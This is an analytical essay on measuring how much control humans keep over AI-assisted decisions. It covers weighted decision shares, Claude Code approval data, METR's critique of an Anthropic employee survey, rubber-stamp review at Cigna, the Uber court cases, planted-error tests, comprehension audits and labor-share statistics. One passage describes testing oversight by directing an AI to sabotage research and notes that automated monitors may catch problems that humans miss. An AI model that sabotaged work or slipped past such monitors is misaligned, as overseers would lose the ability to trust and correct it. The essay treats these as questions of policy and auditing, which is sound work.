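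The basket makes the value judgments explicit, and someone would have to defend them. A legislature might reasonably think loans matter more than board decisions, or that fraud checks should not count at all. It would also need to publish the share for each category as well as the total, so that a rise in one category could not hide a sharp fall in another.

### What counts as human

Under Article 22, a decision with real human involvement is not solely automated. European regulators say in their guidance that a token gesture is not enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. That is a sensible minimum, but it is hard to verify from a log, which usually records only that somebody clicked "approve".

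Anthropic's tool-call study had this problem. In manual checks, Claude's labels were nearly always right when they indicated no human involvement, but they sometimes indicated human involvement where there was none, for example because the agent was processing a message that a person had written. Anthropic therefore treats the estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. The estimates can also be too low, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, outside the records Anthropic can see. So the true figure could be below or above 73%.

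The average also covers very different kinds of work. Humans had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Most of the calls it covers were also low-risk. A regulator setting a limit on consequential decisions would want the human share among the roughly 8,000 calls that appeared irreversible.

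A more basic difficulty is that people can supervise an agent without approving its actions. By default, Claude Code users must approve each action, but they can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Yet the more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between instructions), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble. They may also be attempting harder tasks, which need more correction.

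If only approvals count as human review, these experienced users appear to have given up control. If watching also counts, a firm could claim that someone was watching everything, and this would be hard to disprove because a person who watches and sees no reason to step in leaves no record. Anthropic recommends against requiring people to approve every action, arguing that it would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the agents and benefits from less friction, but its usage data give the argument some support. A rule might count monitoring only where records show that the person had time to intervene and sometimes did.

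Anthropic reports that in the coding sessions, Claude took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert. The experts' sessions also ended in verified success about twice as often. So the people best able to get what they wanted had a smaller share of the actions. This supports counting planning separately from execution and giving planning much more weight.

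Chan and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a checklist. For each high-stakes decision, staff would say whether AI generated the options that people chose from, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, made recommendations that people adopted largely unchanged, or raised a concern that changed the decision. Staff would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe how people oversaw it. The item about options would help detect agenda control. An office could convert the answers into values of hᵢ between 0 and 1, but any conversion would be arbitrary, so it would be better to publish the answers themselves.

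They also propose permission lists, which set out what AI systems may do at each level of human approval, including none. An auditor can check such a list against the software's settings, so it depends less on anyone's memory or goodwill. But the list doesn't show how often AI takes an action that needs no approval, which could be once a year or a million times a day. A company could also list an action as requiring approval when its staff, like many Claude Code users, have turned on automatic approval. The lists are therefore most useful together with logs of what the systems did.

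### Collecting the data

Companies already publish some figures on AI's share of their work, mostly for things that are easy to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by August the company said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases.

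These shares measure who wrote the code, but someone else may have decided what it should do. They also depend on how much code is produced. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If engineers had kept writing the same amount by hand, that growth alone would have reduced the human share to about 12.5%. Anthropic says they now mostly direct and review, so the amount they write has probably fallen too, but the percentage can't separate the two causes. A minimum human share could therefore forbid AI work even when humans would still do as much as before. Publishing the number of human decisions alongside the share would show whether that number had fallen or only the total had grown.

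The share of a project's work that humans do may indicate little about who set its direction. In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment and closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, compared with about 23% for two human researchers working for about a week. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which determined what the agents were trying to achieve, but a count of decisions would put the human share near zero.

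A figure for who leads the research would come closer to measuring influence. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's own estimate in September 2026. The estimate is one of a set of measures that Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced, covering how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. AI's share of Anthropic's work is 26% by leadership and over 80% by authorship of code, so whether the company met a 50% ceiling would depend on which measure the law used. To use the leadership figure in a law, a regulator would need a fixed rule for when an AI leads a project, and would have to say whether the percentage refers to projects, hours or spending.

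Data of this kind come almost entirely from the companies that a limit would bind. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Classifiers like the ones in Anthropic's studies increase this dependence, because the company uses its own model to measure how much that model does. Anthropic checked the classifiers against other records and, for some classifications, by hand, but an outside auditor would need to repeat those checks with a different model and a human-labeled sample.

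Surveys are cheaper than logs and can cover decisions that no software records. They are also easy to get wrong, as was found when one of Anthropic's was examined by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The model had already scored near the top of most of the relevant tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

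METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, found that the lowest answer employees could give was "<50% chance". An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49%, so even a unanimous result could not establish that the chance was very low.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that the company had strongly pressured anyone, though it had read only summaries of the conversations. Because Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied more risk, answers that mistakenly implied less risk would go uncorrected.

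The wording also pointed toward a particular result. The survey's introduction described it as a main input for "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and the table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees could judge such things accurately, because its experiments had found that developers misjudge how much AI affects their work. Anthropic's other survey data give some support to this doubt. In March 2026, the median of 130 research staff estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's latest model as they would without AI, but Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

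METR agreed with the Risk Report's conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and an answer option such as "<1% chance" or a free choice of percentage. A survey of AI's part in decisions should include these easy changes from the start, but respondents would still have an incentive to give convenient answers. Chan and colleagues note that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. If a survey's results could force a company to switch off profitable software, everyone involved would have a stronger reason to understate it.

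Outside inspectors are the obvious remedy, but companies have legitimate secrets. Chan and colleagues rate data on high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive and suggest that companies report it confidentially to governments, perhaps with only industry totals made public. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. An early case suggests that access alone will not let the public check the result. METR saw a good deal of internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. A regulator enforcing a limit would need the legal power to see the underlying records,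 and courts would need some way to examine them if a company appealed.

### Raising the share without giving people more control

A firm that has to meet a minimum can change its records more easily than its operations. The bank could raise its share while the same people did the same work. It could log each loan as 20 approvals, one for each page or check. That would give it 200,010 human decisions out of 1,200,010, raising its share from about 1% to about 17%. It could also log each day's fraud checks as a single decision to run the software, or relabel them as "alerts" and leave them out of the count.

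| What the bank logs | Human share by count | Human share by value |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision once | 1.0% | 93% |
| Each loan as 20 approvals | 17% | 93% |
| Each day's fraud checks as one decision | 96% | 93% |
| Fraud checks as alerts, not decisions | 100% | 100% |

The definition of a single decision matters whatever the weights. Weighting by value keeps splitting and bundling from changing the human share as long as the parts add up to the whole, so that each of the 20 approvals counts for $1,000 of the loan. If the bank could assign the full $20,000 to each approval, the human share by value would rise to about 99%. A fixed basket stops the bank from using extra loan approvals to offset automated fraud checks, but the bank can still split decisions within a category. If officers reviewed only half the loans, the bank could raise the human share of lending from 50% to 95% by logging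 each reviewed loan 20 times and each automated loan once.

No weighting rule protects against relabeling, because relabeling removes decisions before anyone weighs them. A similar trick is to call an automated refusal a "recommendation" and have a clerk confirm it. Colorado's test would still cover the software if it was a substantial factor in the refusal, whereas Article 22 would apply or not depending on whether the clerk really took part in the decision.

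Moving the real choice to an earlier stage is harder to detect because every entry in the log can be accurate. Suppose 100,000 people apply to the bank for loans of $20,000. The software turns away 90,000 of them as "incomplete" or "ineligible", and the officers carefully review the other 10,000. If the log begins when a file reaches an officer, humans review every application in it. Counting the people turned away would reduce the bank's human share by value from 93% to 27%, and its score on the fixed basket from 90% to about 50%. The hiring software described earlier also screened people out at this stage.

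In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, the agency could have said that it only produced a number, and the lender could have said that a human made the decision. A definition of the human decision share could likewise count any automated step that usually settles the result as a decision.

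Firms could also claim credit for human choices about how software is set up. A manager who sets the threshold for the fraud software influences a million checks, and that influence is real if changing the threshold changes what gets blocked. But if the bank could attribute all million checks to the manager, every AI system that a person switched on would count as 100% human-controlled. It would be safer to record setting the threshold as a human decision in its own category and count the individual checks as automated.

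An auditor could avoid many of these problems by sampling outcomes instead of relying on the firm's log. The auditor would randomly select people whose payment the bank blocked or whose application it accepted or refused, then find out who or what decided each case. A loan with twenty approvals would then count once, and a blocked payment would count whether or not the bank called it an alert. A sample of 1,000 cases in a category would estimate its human share to within about three percentage points, which is accurate enough for most limits and takes far less work than logging everything. The sample would have to be drawn from a pool that includes the 90,000 applicants whom the software turned away, so the law would need to make the bank keep their records.

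## Testing whether human review is real

An auditor who samples a bank's outcomes can establish that a person signed a loan refusal, but not that the person read the application first. A rule that counts reviewed decisions encourages rubber-stamping (approval without scrutiny), because a signature satisfies the rule and takes far less effort than a review. Some reviewers rubber-stamp deliberately, while others do it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when they have evidence against it. Reviewers with this bias may sincerely believe they are checking.

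### Doctors who signed denials in bulk

An extreme case comes from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica and its partner The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna handled some of these reviews. An algorithm checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those for which Cigna would pay for the test or treatment. If it wasn't, a company doctor signed off on the denial, usually as part of a batch, a process one former Cigna doctor described by saying, "We literally click and submit."

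Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month. Cigna would have needed about 30 doctors working full time that month to spend five minutes on each of those 60,000 claims. Yet because a doctor signed off on every denial, all 300,000 would count as reviewed in the human decision share.

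Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for routine screenings and affected only who paid for care that patients had already received. It also said it was "incorrect" that doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details.

Mistakes in this system were seldom discovered, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and found that the test had been necessary. A regulator who judged the quality of review by the number of successful appeals would have missed the patients who paid the bill without appealing.

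### Why reviewers defer

Cigna's doctors had little time and no evident reward for objecting. Each month the company sent them a scorecard showing how many of these cases they had cleared. It also set time targets for other reviews. Dashboards from early 2022 listed a four-minute target for deciding whether to approve an expensive procedure or medicine in advance, according to a news report republished by PNHP, a US physicians' organization. Doctors complained to a colleague that they could not do a good job in that time.

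Reviewers may also defer because the machine is usually right. If software makes one serious mistake in a hundred decisions, a careful reviewer will read 99 acceptable decisions for every seriously flawed one, and after a few weeks the next file will not seem worth an hour. Incentives also favor approval, because a reviewer who approves a bad recommendation can share the blame with the software, while one who rejects a good recommendation has to explain why. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader argues that human oversight becomes ceremonial when managers have to defend every departure from an algorithm. Bader offers no data on how often this happens, but a firm could check for the problem by comparing the paperwork it requires for approvals and objections.

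Reviewers may lose the skill to object, or never acquire it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite two studies. In Shen and Tamkin's randomized experiments (2026), developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average did not finish significantly faster. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) found that people who relied on a language model to write essays remembered less of them and felt less ownership of them. Neither study counted how many AI errors people catch, so both are indirect evidence about reviewers, although reviewers of AI-written software do have to read and debug code.

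Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked the machine more and showed less automation bias. This is a reason to test reviewers even if the tests are imperfect, since knowing they might be tested could make them more careful.

### Steady review counts, less scrutiny

An increase in volume alone can make review less thorough without changing the number of signatures. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 open-source code repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI, where anyone can see who reviewed a proposed change and what they wrote. By the second quarter of 2026, about 17% of changes carried traces of AI authorship, which is a minimum because many tools leave no trace. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024.

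Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected AI use. But their comments on those changes fell from about 4 per thousand lines in early 2024 to 1.8 in June 2026. The figure for changes with detected AI use was 1.4. A limit based on the share of changes that humans review would have shown almost no decline.

The drop in scrutiny may be smaller than it looks, because the changes also grew longer. Average comments per reviewed change without detected AI use, calculated from the same data, fell from about 1.45 to about 1.1, a drop of a quarter rather than a half. Reviewers might also have less to say if automated checks now catch the trivial mistakes.

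The steepest fall was among 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only about 20% in June 2026. In the repositories that were active throughout the study, the rate fell only to around 40%. Bodkin and colleagues selected the accounts by volume and did not establish how much of the accounts' code AI wrote.

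### What courts and regulators accept as human involvement

EU law already has to distinguish real review from token review, because Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions. The best-known test of that boundary began when Uber closed the accounts of four drivers it accused of fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged suspected fraud, and that staff then investigated each case under internal protocols, with two of them having to agree before an account was closed. In 2021 an Amsterdam district court accepted this explanation and, according to the law firm De Clercq, ruled that the decisions had involved "meaningful human intervention".

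The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023 about three of the four drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the outcome, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them respond. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the staff worked in Kraków, and that the judges had no examples or figures for cases where this team had spoken to a flagged driver before deciding. Eurofound (2023), an EU agency that studies working conditions, summarizes the court's view of the reviews as "only a symbolic act".

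The same written procedure satisfied the first court but not the appeal judges, who wanted evidence that staff had affected the result and expected Uber to supply it. A binding limit could adopt the same rule and treat a decision as automated unless the firm can show what the reviewer contributed.

The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible enough for the court. An interview is better evidence than a click, but a firm could easily fake one by having a clerk telephone every driver, read out the accusation and close the account whatever the driver said.

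The appeal rulings also made token review more valuable to companies. In related cases decided the same day, drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola asked for explanations of how algorithms assigned rides, set prices and scored them for fraud. The judges granted most of the drivers' requests, but held that the right to such an explanation covers only solely automated decisions. Under that reading, a human signature can remove a company's duty to explain. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) objects that people may need an explanation just as much when a human makes the final decision based largely on an algorithm's output.

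In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other account closures between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French privacy regulator CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence" of human involvement. Uber has appealed, and Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports the company's reply that its policy includes human reviews. Because the authority found no human review, rather than token review, the fine doesn't settle how much a reviewer has to do.

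European guidance requires a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change a decision. According to BDK Advokati, the reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. Cigna's bulk denials would probably fail this second test, because the doctors had the authority and training but never opened the files.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Lawyers writing for the legal publisher Chambers say the involvement must be active and genuine, and must come from someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. This minimum is much the same as the EU's, but the UK treats solely automated decisions differently. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to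 permission with safeguards, in force since February 5, 2026. A British firm that can automate openly has less reason to pretend that a human decided, but a law requiring a minimum human share would bring that reason back.

Many firms fall short of even this minimum. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), engaged with more than 30 employers and reported in March 2026 that employers often relied on automated hiring tools without effective human oversight, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. In May, an ICO impact assessment (2026) cited evidence that organizations were applying the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently. The assessment accompanied *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the ICO's draft guidance to clarify the new rules.

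These legal tests concern whether a reviewer could have changed the decision. They set no minimum for how often reviewers notice that a decision is wrong, which a society-wide indicator would need to measure.

### Time per case and override rates

An auditor has four main ways to find out whether reviewers are really checking.

| Test | What it measures | An easy way to game it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
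| Time per case | Whether the reviewer had time to read the file | Leave the file open on the screen | Very low, since most software already records it |
| Override rate | How often reviewers change the outcome | Overturn sound decisions | Very low |
| Planted errors | How many known errors reviewers catch | Warn the staff, or plant obvious errors | Moderate, since someone has to invent realistic errors |
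| Unaided explanation | Whether the people responsible understand what they approved | Coach a spokesperson | High, often several days of a specialist's time |

Review times are mainly useful for showing that a file wasn't properly reviewed. Nobody reads a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer who has one open for ten minutes may not have read it. A strict minimum time would also make reviewers waste time on easy cases. An auditor could instead estimate how long a typical file takes to read and look more closely at any team that is regularly faster.

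Requiring a minimum override rate would do harm, although the rate seems more informative because each override shows that a human changed something. Suppose the bank's software proposes 10,000 loan decisions, of which 100 are wrong, and the law requires officers to overrule at least 5%, or 500. If they find all 100 errors, they still have to overturn 400 sound decisions. If they find only 30 errors, they have to overturn 470 sound ones, and the bank ends up with 540 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if nobody had reviewed anything.

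The harm increases as the software improves. If the software made only 10 errors in 10,000 decisions, even perfect reviewers would have to reverse 490 good decisions to meet the requirement. If it made 2,000 errors, reviewers could comply by correcting 500 and leaving the other 1,500 uncorrected. A firm could also set its software to propose some absurd refusals for reviewers to reverse, which would meet the requirement without affecting any real decision.

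Override rates are still worth collecting, as long as no penalty depends on them. An auditor should ask questions if a team never overrules software that is known to make mistakes, or if overrides stop the week after a manager sets a new speed target. Auditors need other evidence to interpret the rate. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the intervention rates AI companies publish do not distinguish people who understand an agent's code from people who step in only because the result failed.

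### Planted errors

Airports test their baggage screeners with software that inserts a fake image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the image, the software reveals that it was a test. If the screener misses it, the software records the miss. The images also give screeners practice at spotting bombs, since most of them will never see a real one at work.

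The same method can show whether reviewers of AI decisions are rubber-stamping, as *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests. Its results can be combined with the amount of review to give the effective review share:

effective review share = fraction of decisions reviewed × fraction of errors that reviewers catch

Suppose the bank's officers review 95% of its loan decisions, which makes the human decision share 95%. An auditor hides 100 seriously flawed files among those they review, and they catch 30. The effective review share is 0.95 × 0.30, or 28.5%. If errors are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed loans, review stops about 28.5% of all errors.

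The auditor cannot be sure of the 30% because another hundred files might have given a different result. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) ≈ 0.09

or 9 percentage points either way. So the true catch rate is probably between 21% and 39%, and the effective review share between 20% and 37%. If the legal minimum were 25%, this test could not establish whether the bank complied. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 900 planted files, nearly one for every ten real ones. Officers would then see so many errors that they might become more alert than usual, and the test would overstate how well they normally perform. A regulator could avoid this by planting fewer files at each bank and combining the results over several years, though it would then be slower to detect a decline.

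Unlike a limit on the human decision share, a limit on the effective review share would reward more careful review. If the bank reviewed only 40% of its loans and caught 80% of the errors in them, its effective review share would be 32%, slightly better than before. The same officers would have more than twice as long for each file. A rule requiring people to review 95% of decisions would forbid this arrangement, even though it catches more errors.

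The auditor should record how often officers reject sound files as well as the catch rate, because officers who rejected every application would catch every planted error. Officers who rejected 30% of files at random would catch about 30 of the 100 planted errors, the same score as in the example, without reading anything. A 30% catch rate reflects real scrutiny if officers reject only 2% of sound files, but no scrutiny if they reject 30% of them.

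Testing reviewers with planted errors takes more work in lending than in airport screening. A screener can check a fictional bag in a few seconds, but a convincing loan file needs consistent pay slips, tax records and bank statements, and if an officer approves it, someone has to cancel the loan before any money goes out. A bank that prepares the files itself can choose obvious mistakes or tell staff which week to be careful, so an outside auditor should prepare them. Officers may still learn to recognize the planted files, for example because the applicant never answers the phone.

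A commenter on the forum post also objects that planted errors test for the failures designers expect. Reviewers may catch every falsified income but miss a new kind of bias that no auditor thought to plant. The commenter adds that institutions can fail even after someone spots a problem, because staff fear legal liability or respond too slowly. The auditor can partly address this second problem by letting each planted file run to the last step before payment and counting it as caught only if somebody stopped the loan.

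Chan and colleagues propose a similar test for AI companies. A company would direct an AI system to sabotage the company's research and see whether its normal oversight caught the sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues note that this mainly tests automated monitoring. The monitor might catch the sabotage even if the people who rely on it understood very little.

### Comprehension audits

Planted errors suit decisions that people repeat thousands of times. They are much less useful for a new way of training an AI model, which a company may introduce only once and for which auditors have no known correct answer to check against. For such work, Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to independent examiners. These audits are plausibly needed, because people can approve AI research without understanding it. Anthropic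 estimates that Claude leads 26% of the company's research work, under a definition that requires a person to supervise and approve the results but not to understand them. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

The auditors would examine what Bodkin and colleagues call a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to a training recipe. It counts as one contribution even if hundreds of AI agents worked on it, and whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for it. Defining the unit by the purpose of the work avoids the problem of splitting and bundling decisions.

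Auditors pick some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team that produces more code while its reviewers comment less. They study the code, results and records without telling the team, then give short notice of a meeting that might last up to ninety minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or compose answers. The auditors ask follow-up questions and look for evidence that the team understood the work when approving it, not only after the notice arrived.

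For each important aspect, at least one person on the team must be able to answer questions. The standard is a deep understanding of the design, the code's behavior and the process, and good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain what inside the AI model causes its behavior, because even experts often can't.

A fictional case in the paper shows why follow-up questions matter. A team has built software that tests different versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one, and AI agents wrote about 70% of the code. The team leader describes the design well and says the software excludes any test that stops early. When an auditor asks to see where this happens, a colleague finds that the software instead fills in the missing scores with typical ones. An unfinished test could therefore beat a finished one, and nobody on the team knows whether that has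 happened. The team fails the audit, even though people had reviewed every change to the code.

The auditors can give three grades, each with its own consequences:

- A pass may come with optional recommendations.
- A conditional pass covers gaps in less critical areas, or gaps left by someone's departure, and sets a deadline for fixing them.
- A failure pauses the release of every system that depends on the work, including internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem.

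After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. A team that didn't hold the meeting in time would face the same pause until it did. Teams could appeal to a review board, but restrictions would stay in force during the appeal. Individuals would face no discipline, because fear of punishment would encourage them to hide what they don't know. Poor judgment alone would not count as a failure if the team could explain what it did.

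A fairly small number of random audits can detect a widespread problem. If a fraction f of contributions would fail, the chance that n independent audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance takes 17 audits if a quarter of contributions would fail, and 90 if only 5% would. That many audits is enough to trigger closer scrutiny, but a few dozen would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

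No AI company has tried the method yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over about three months. They estimate that it would take 150 hours of the company's time and 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 auditor hours for each contribution. That is a small expense for a company that spends billions on computing, but far too much to spend on auditing a decision about a $20,000 loan. Bodkin and colleagues recommend starting with the leading AI developers, and they acknowledge that the method may be hard to extend to AI research more broadly, partly because few people have the expertise to conduct the audits.

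A team could cram before the meeting or recite answers that AI wrote. Short notice and unpredictable questions make both harder. Because only one person has to understand each aspect, a company could also employ a few specialists to study the agents' work and pass audits while everyone else approved that work without reading it. The auditors would check that whoever attends worked on the contribution, but a company could give its specialists a small part in every project. The auditors may also go easy on a company that pays them or controls their access, so Bodkin and colleagues favor mandatory audits in which the company cannot choose its auditor.

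Even passing the test honestly shows only that a team understands a system, not that the team can influence it. A team might explain an automated research system perfectly and still be unable to change its direction, because the agents work too fast or managers have already committed to the release date. Auditors could check for this by asking the team to reverse a few decisions, as with the two software companies.

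## Using the labor share

The labor share is the part of national income that pays for human work. Statisticians calculate it from payrolls, tax records and company accounts, so it does not require an examiner to judge whether a reviewer understood a decision, which can take days. It also has a much longer record than the other indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose. But it measures pay, so it is evidence of human influence only to the extent that pay and influence move together.

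labor share = pay and benefits for human work / total income

Most of the examples below use an economy with a total income of 100 a year, of which employers pay 60 in wages and benefits. The other 40 goes to owners, lenders, landlords and the self-employed, and to replacing worn-out equipment. Under the simplest method, the labor share is 60%.

### Choices in the calculation

The United States publishes two main versions of the labor share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) covers businesses outside farming, which produce about 76% of GDP. The Bureau first estimated their labor share at 52.9% for the second quarter of 2026, then revised it to 52.8% (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The other version uses Commerce Department data to compare employees' pay and benefits with the income of the whole economy. Main Street Independent's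 *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that the third-quarter figure puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. If a law set a floor of 50%, the country would meet it on the Bureau's measure but not on the Commerce Department's.

The table shows how far the result can move in the example economy when only the method changes.

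| Method | Calculation | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| Count employees' pay only | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Treat in-house software worth 5 as a running cost | 60 / 95 | 63% |
| Add the self-employed at employees' hourly pay | 66 / 100 | 66% |
| Leave out 10 of homeowners' imputed rent | 60 / 90 | 67% |
| Count all self-employed income as pay | 70 / 100 | 70% |
| Subtract 16 of depreciation from total income | 60 / 84 | 71% |

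A self-employed plumber's earnings pay for both the plumber's work and van, and nobody records the split. The table assumes that the self-employed earn 10 in total and work a tenth as many hours as employees. The Bureau values their work at the hourly pay of employees in their sector, so it counts 6 of the 10 as labor income. This estimate is reasonable for plumbers but poor for a consultant who charges five times an employee's rate.

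Housing affects the labor share because national accounts treat homeowners as landlords who rent their homes to themselves. If this imputed rent rose from 10 to 15 and nothing else changed, including pay, the labor share would fall from 60% to 57%. The Bureau avoids this problem by excluding owner-occupied housing.

When programmers write software for their own employer, US statisticians now count the software as an investment, which adds to output and to profits. They used to treat the programmers' pay as a running cost, so the software added nothing to output. The change lowers the labor share in any economy where employers produce a lot of software this way, even if programmers earn what they did before.

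Stock pay makes it harder to separate workers from owners. US statisticians generally count the gain on an employee's stock options as pay when the employee exercises them, so a rising stock market can raise recorded wages. If the employee keeps the shares, later gains do not count as national income. Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* quotes the economics commentator Greg Ip, who groups "superstar employees" with businesses and shareholders on the side of capital.

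Depreciation, the value that equipment loses each year, could matter more as companies buy more computers for AI. Suppose the example economy switches to computing equipment that wears out faster, so that depreciation rises from 16 to 24. The gross share, which ignores depreciation, stays at 60%. The net share rises from 60/84, or 71%, to 60/76, or 79%, even though workers still receive 60, because the income left for everyone else falls from 24 to 16. If the law required a net share of at least 70%, the minimum wage bill would fall from 58.8 to 53.2. Employers could then cut total pay from 60 by more than a tenth and still comply.

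The gross share is the safer basis for a limit on lost influence. When a company spends money on replacing chips, it still directs workers, energy and factories toward making chips, even though shareholders can't spend that money. The net share also depends on an estimate of how long equipment lasts. If a company buys $30 billion of servers, depreciation is $10 billion a year if the servers are expected to last three years, but $5 billion if they are expected to last six.

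### The long decline

The Bureau's measure of the US labor share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960, according to a chart by Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. It was still 63.9% in early 2000, as Popular Information notes, so it fell about 2 percentage points in four decades and then about 11 in the next 26 years. The Commerce Department's version, employees' share of gross domestic income, fell from 58% in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Angelo (2026), in *The 45-year decline of the middle class costs you $12,000 a year*, and has since fallen almost two more points. Kulveit and colleagues describe the US share as having stayed near 60% for over a century, which was once a standard observation in economics, but neither series supports it now.

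The labor share has also fallen outside the United States, though less steeply. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, estimated in its *World Employment and Social Outlook: September 2024 Update* that the global labor share had fallen by 1.6 percentage points since 2004, to about 52%.

Economists disagree about how much of the decline in the US labor share is real. *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng, 2020) concluded that the accounting treatment of software, research and similar investments explained the entire fall. The think tank ITIF attributes the decline to faster growth in other parts of national income. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries rose 68%, while rental income, including homeowners' imputed rent, rose 92%, and business transfers, such as donations and customers'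 unpaid debts, rose 125%. ITIF concludes that the country has a housing shortage rather than a wage problem.

The housing argument cannot explain the Bureau's record low, because the Bureau leaves out owner-occupied housing. The software argument is a stronger explanation for the older decline, but Koh and colleagues published before most of the latest drop. Their argument is also partly a dispute about what the labor share means. If software companies do collect more of the country's income than factories once did, that money is going to their owners, however statisticians used to record it.

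Even if the fall is real, AI did not start it. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalization among the causes. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, by Bivens and Zipperer, argues that wages grew slowly because policy decisions strengthened employers, partly by letting the minimum wage erode, and that technology had little to do with it. Changes in union law or trade could therefore trigger a limit on the labor share, as AI could. Someone who cares about lost influence from any cause may welcome that, but it would be unfair to hold AI companies responsible for the whole fall.

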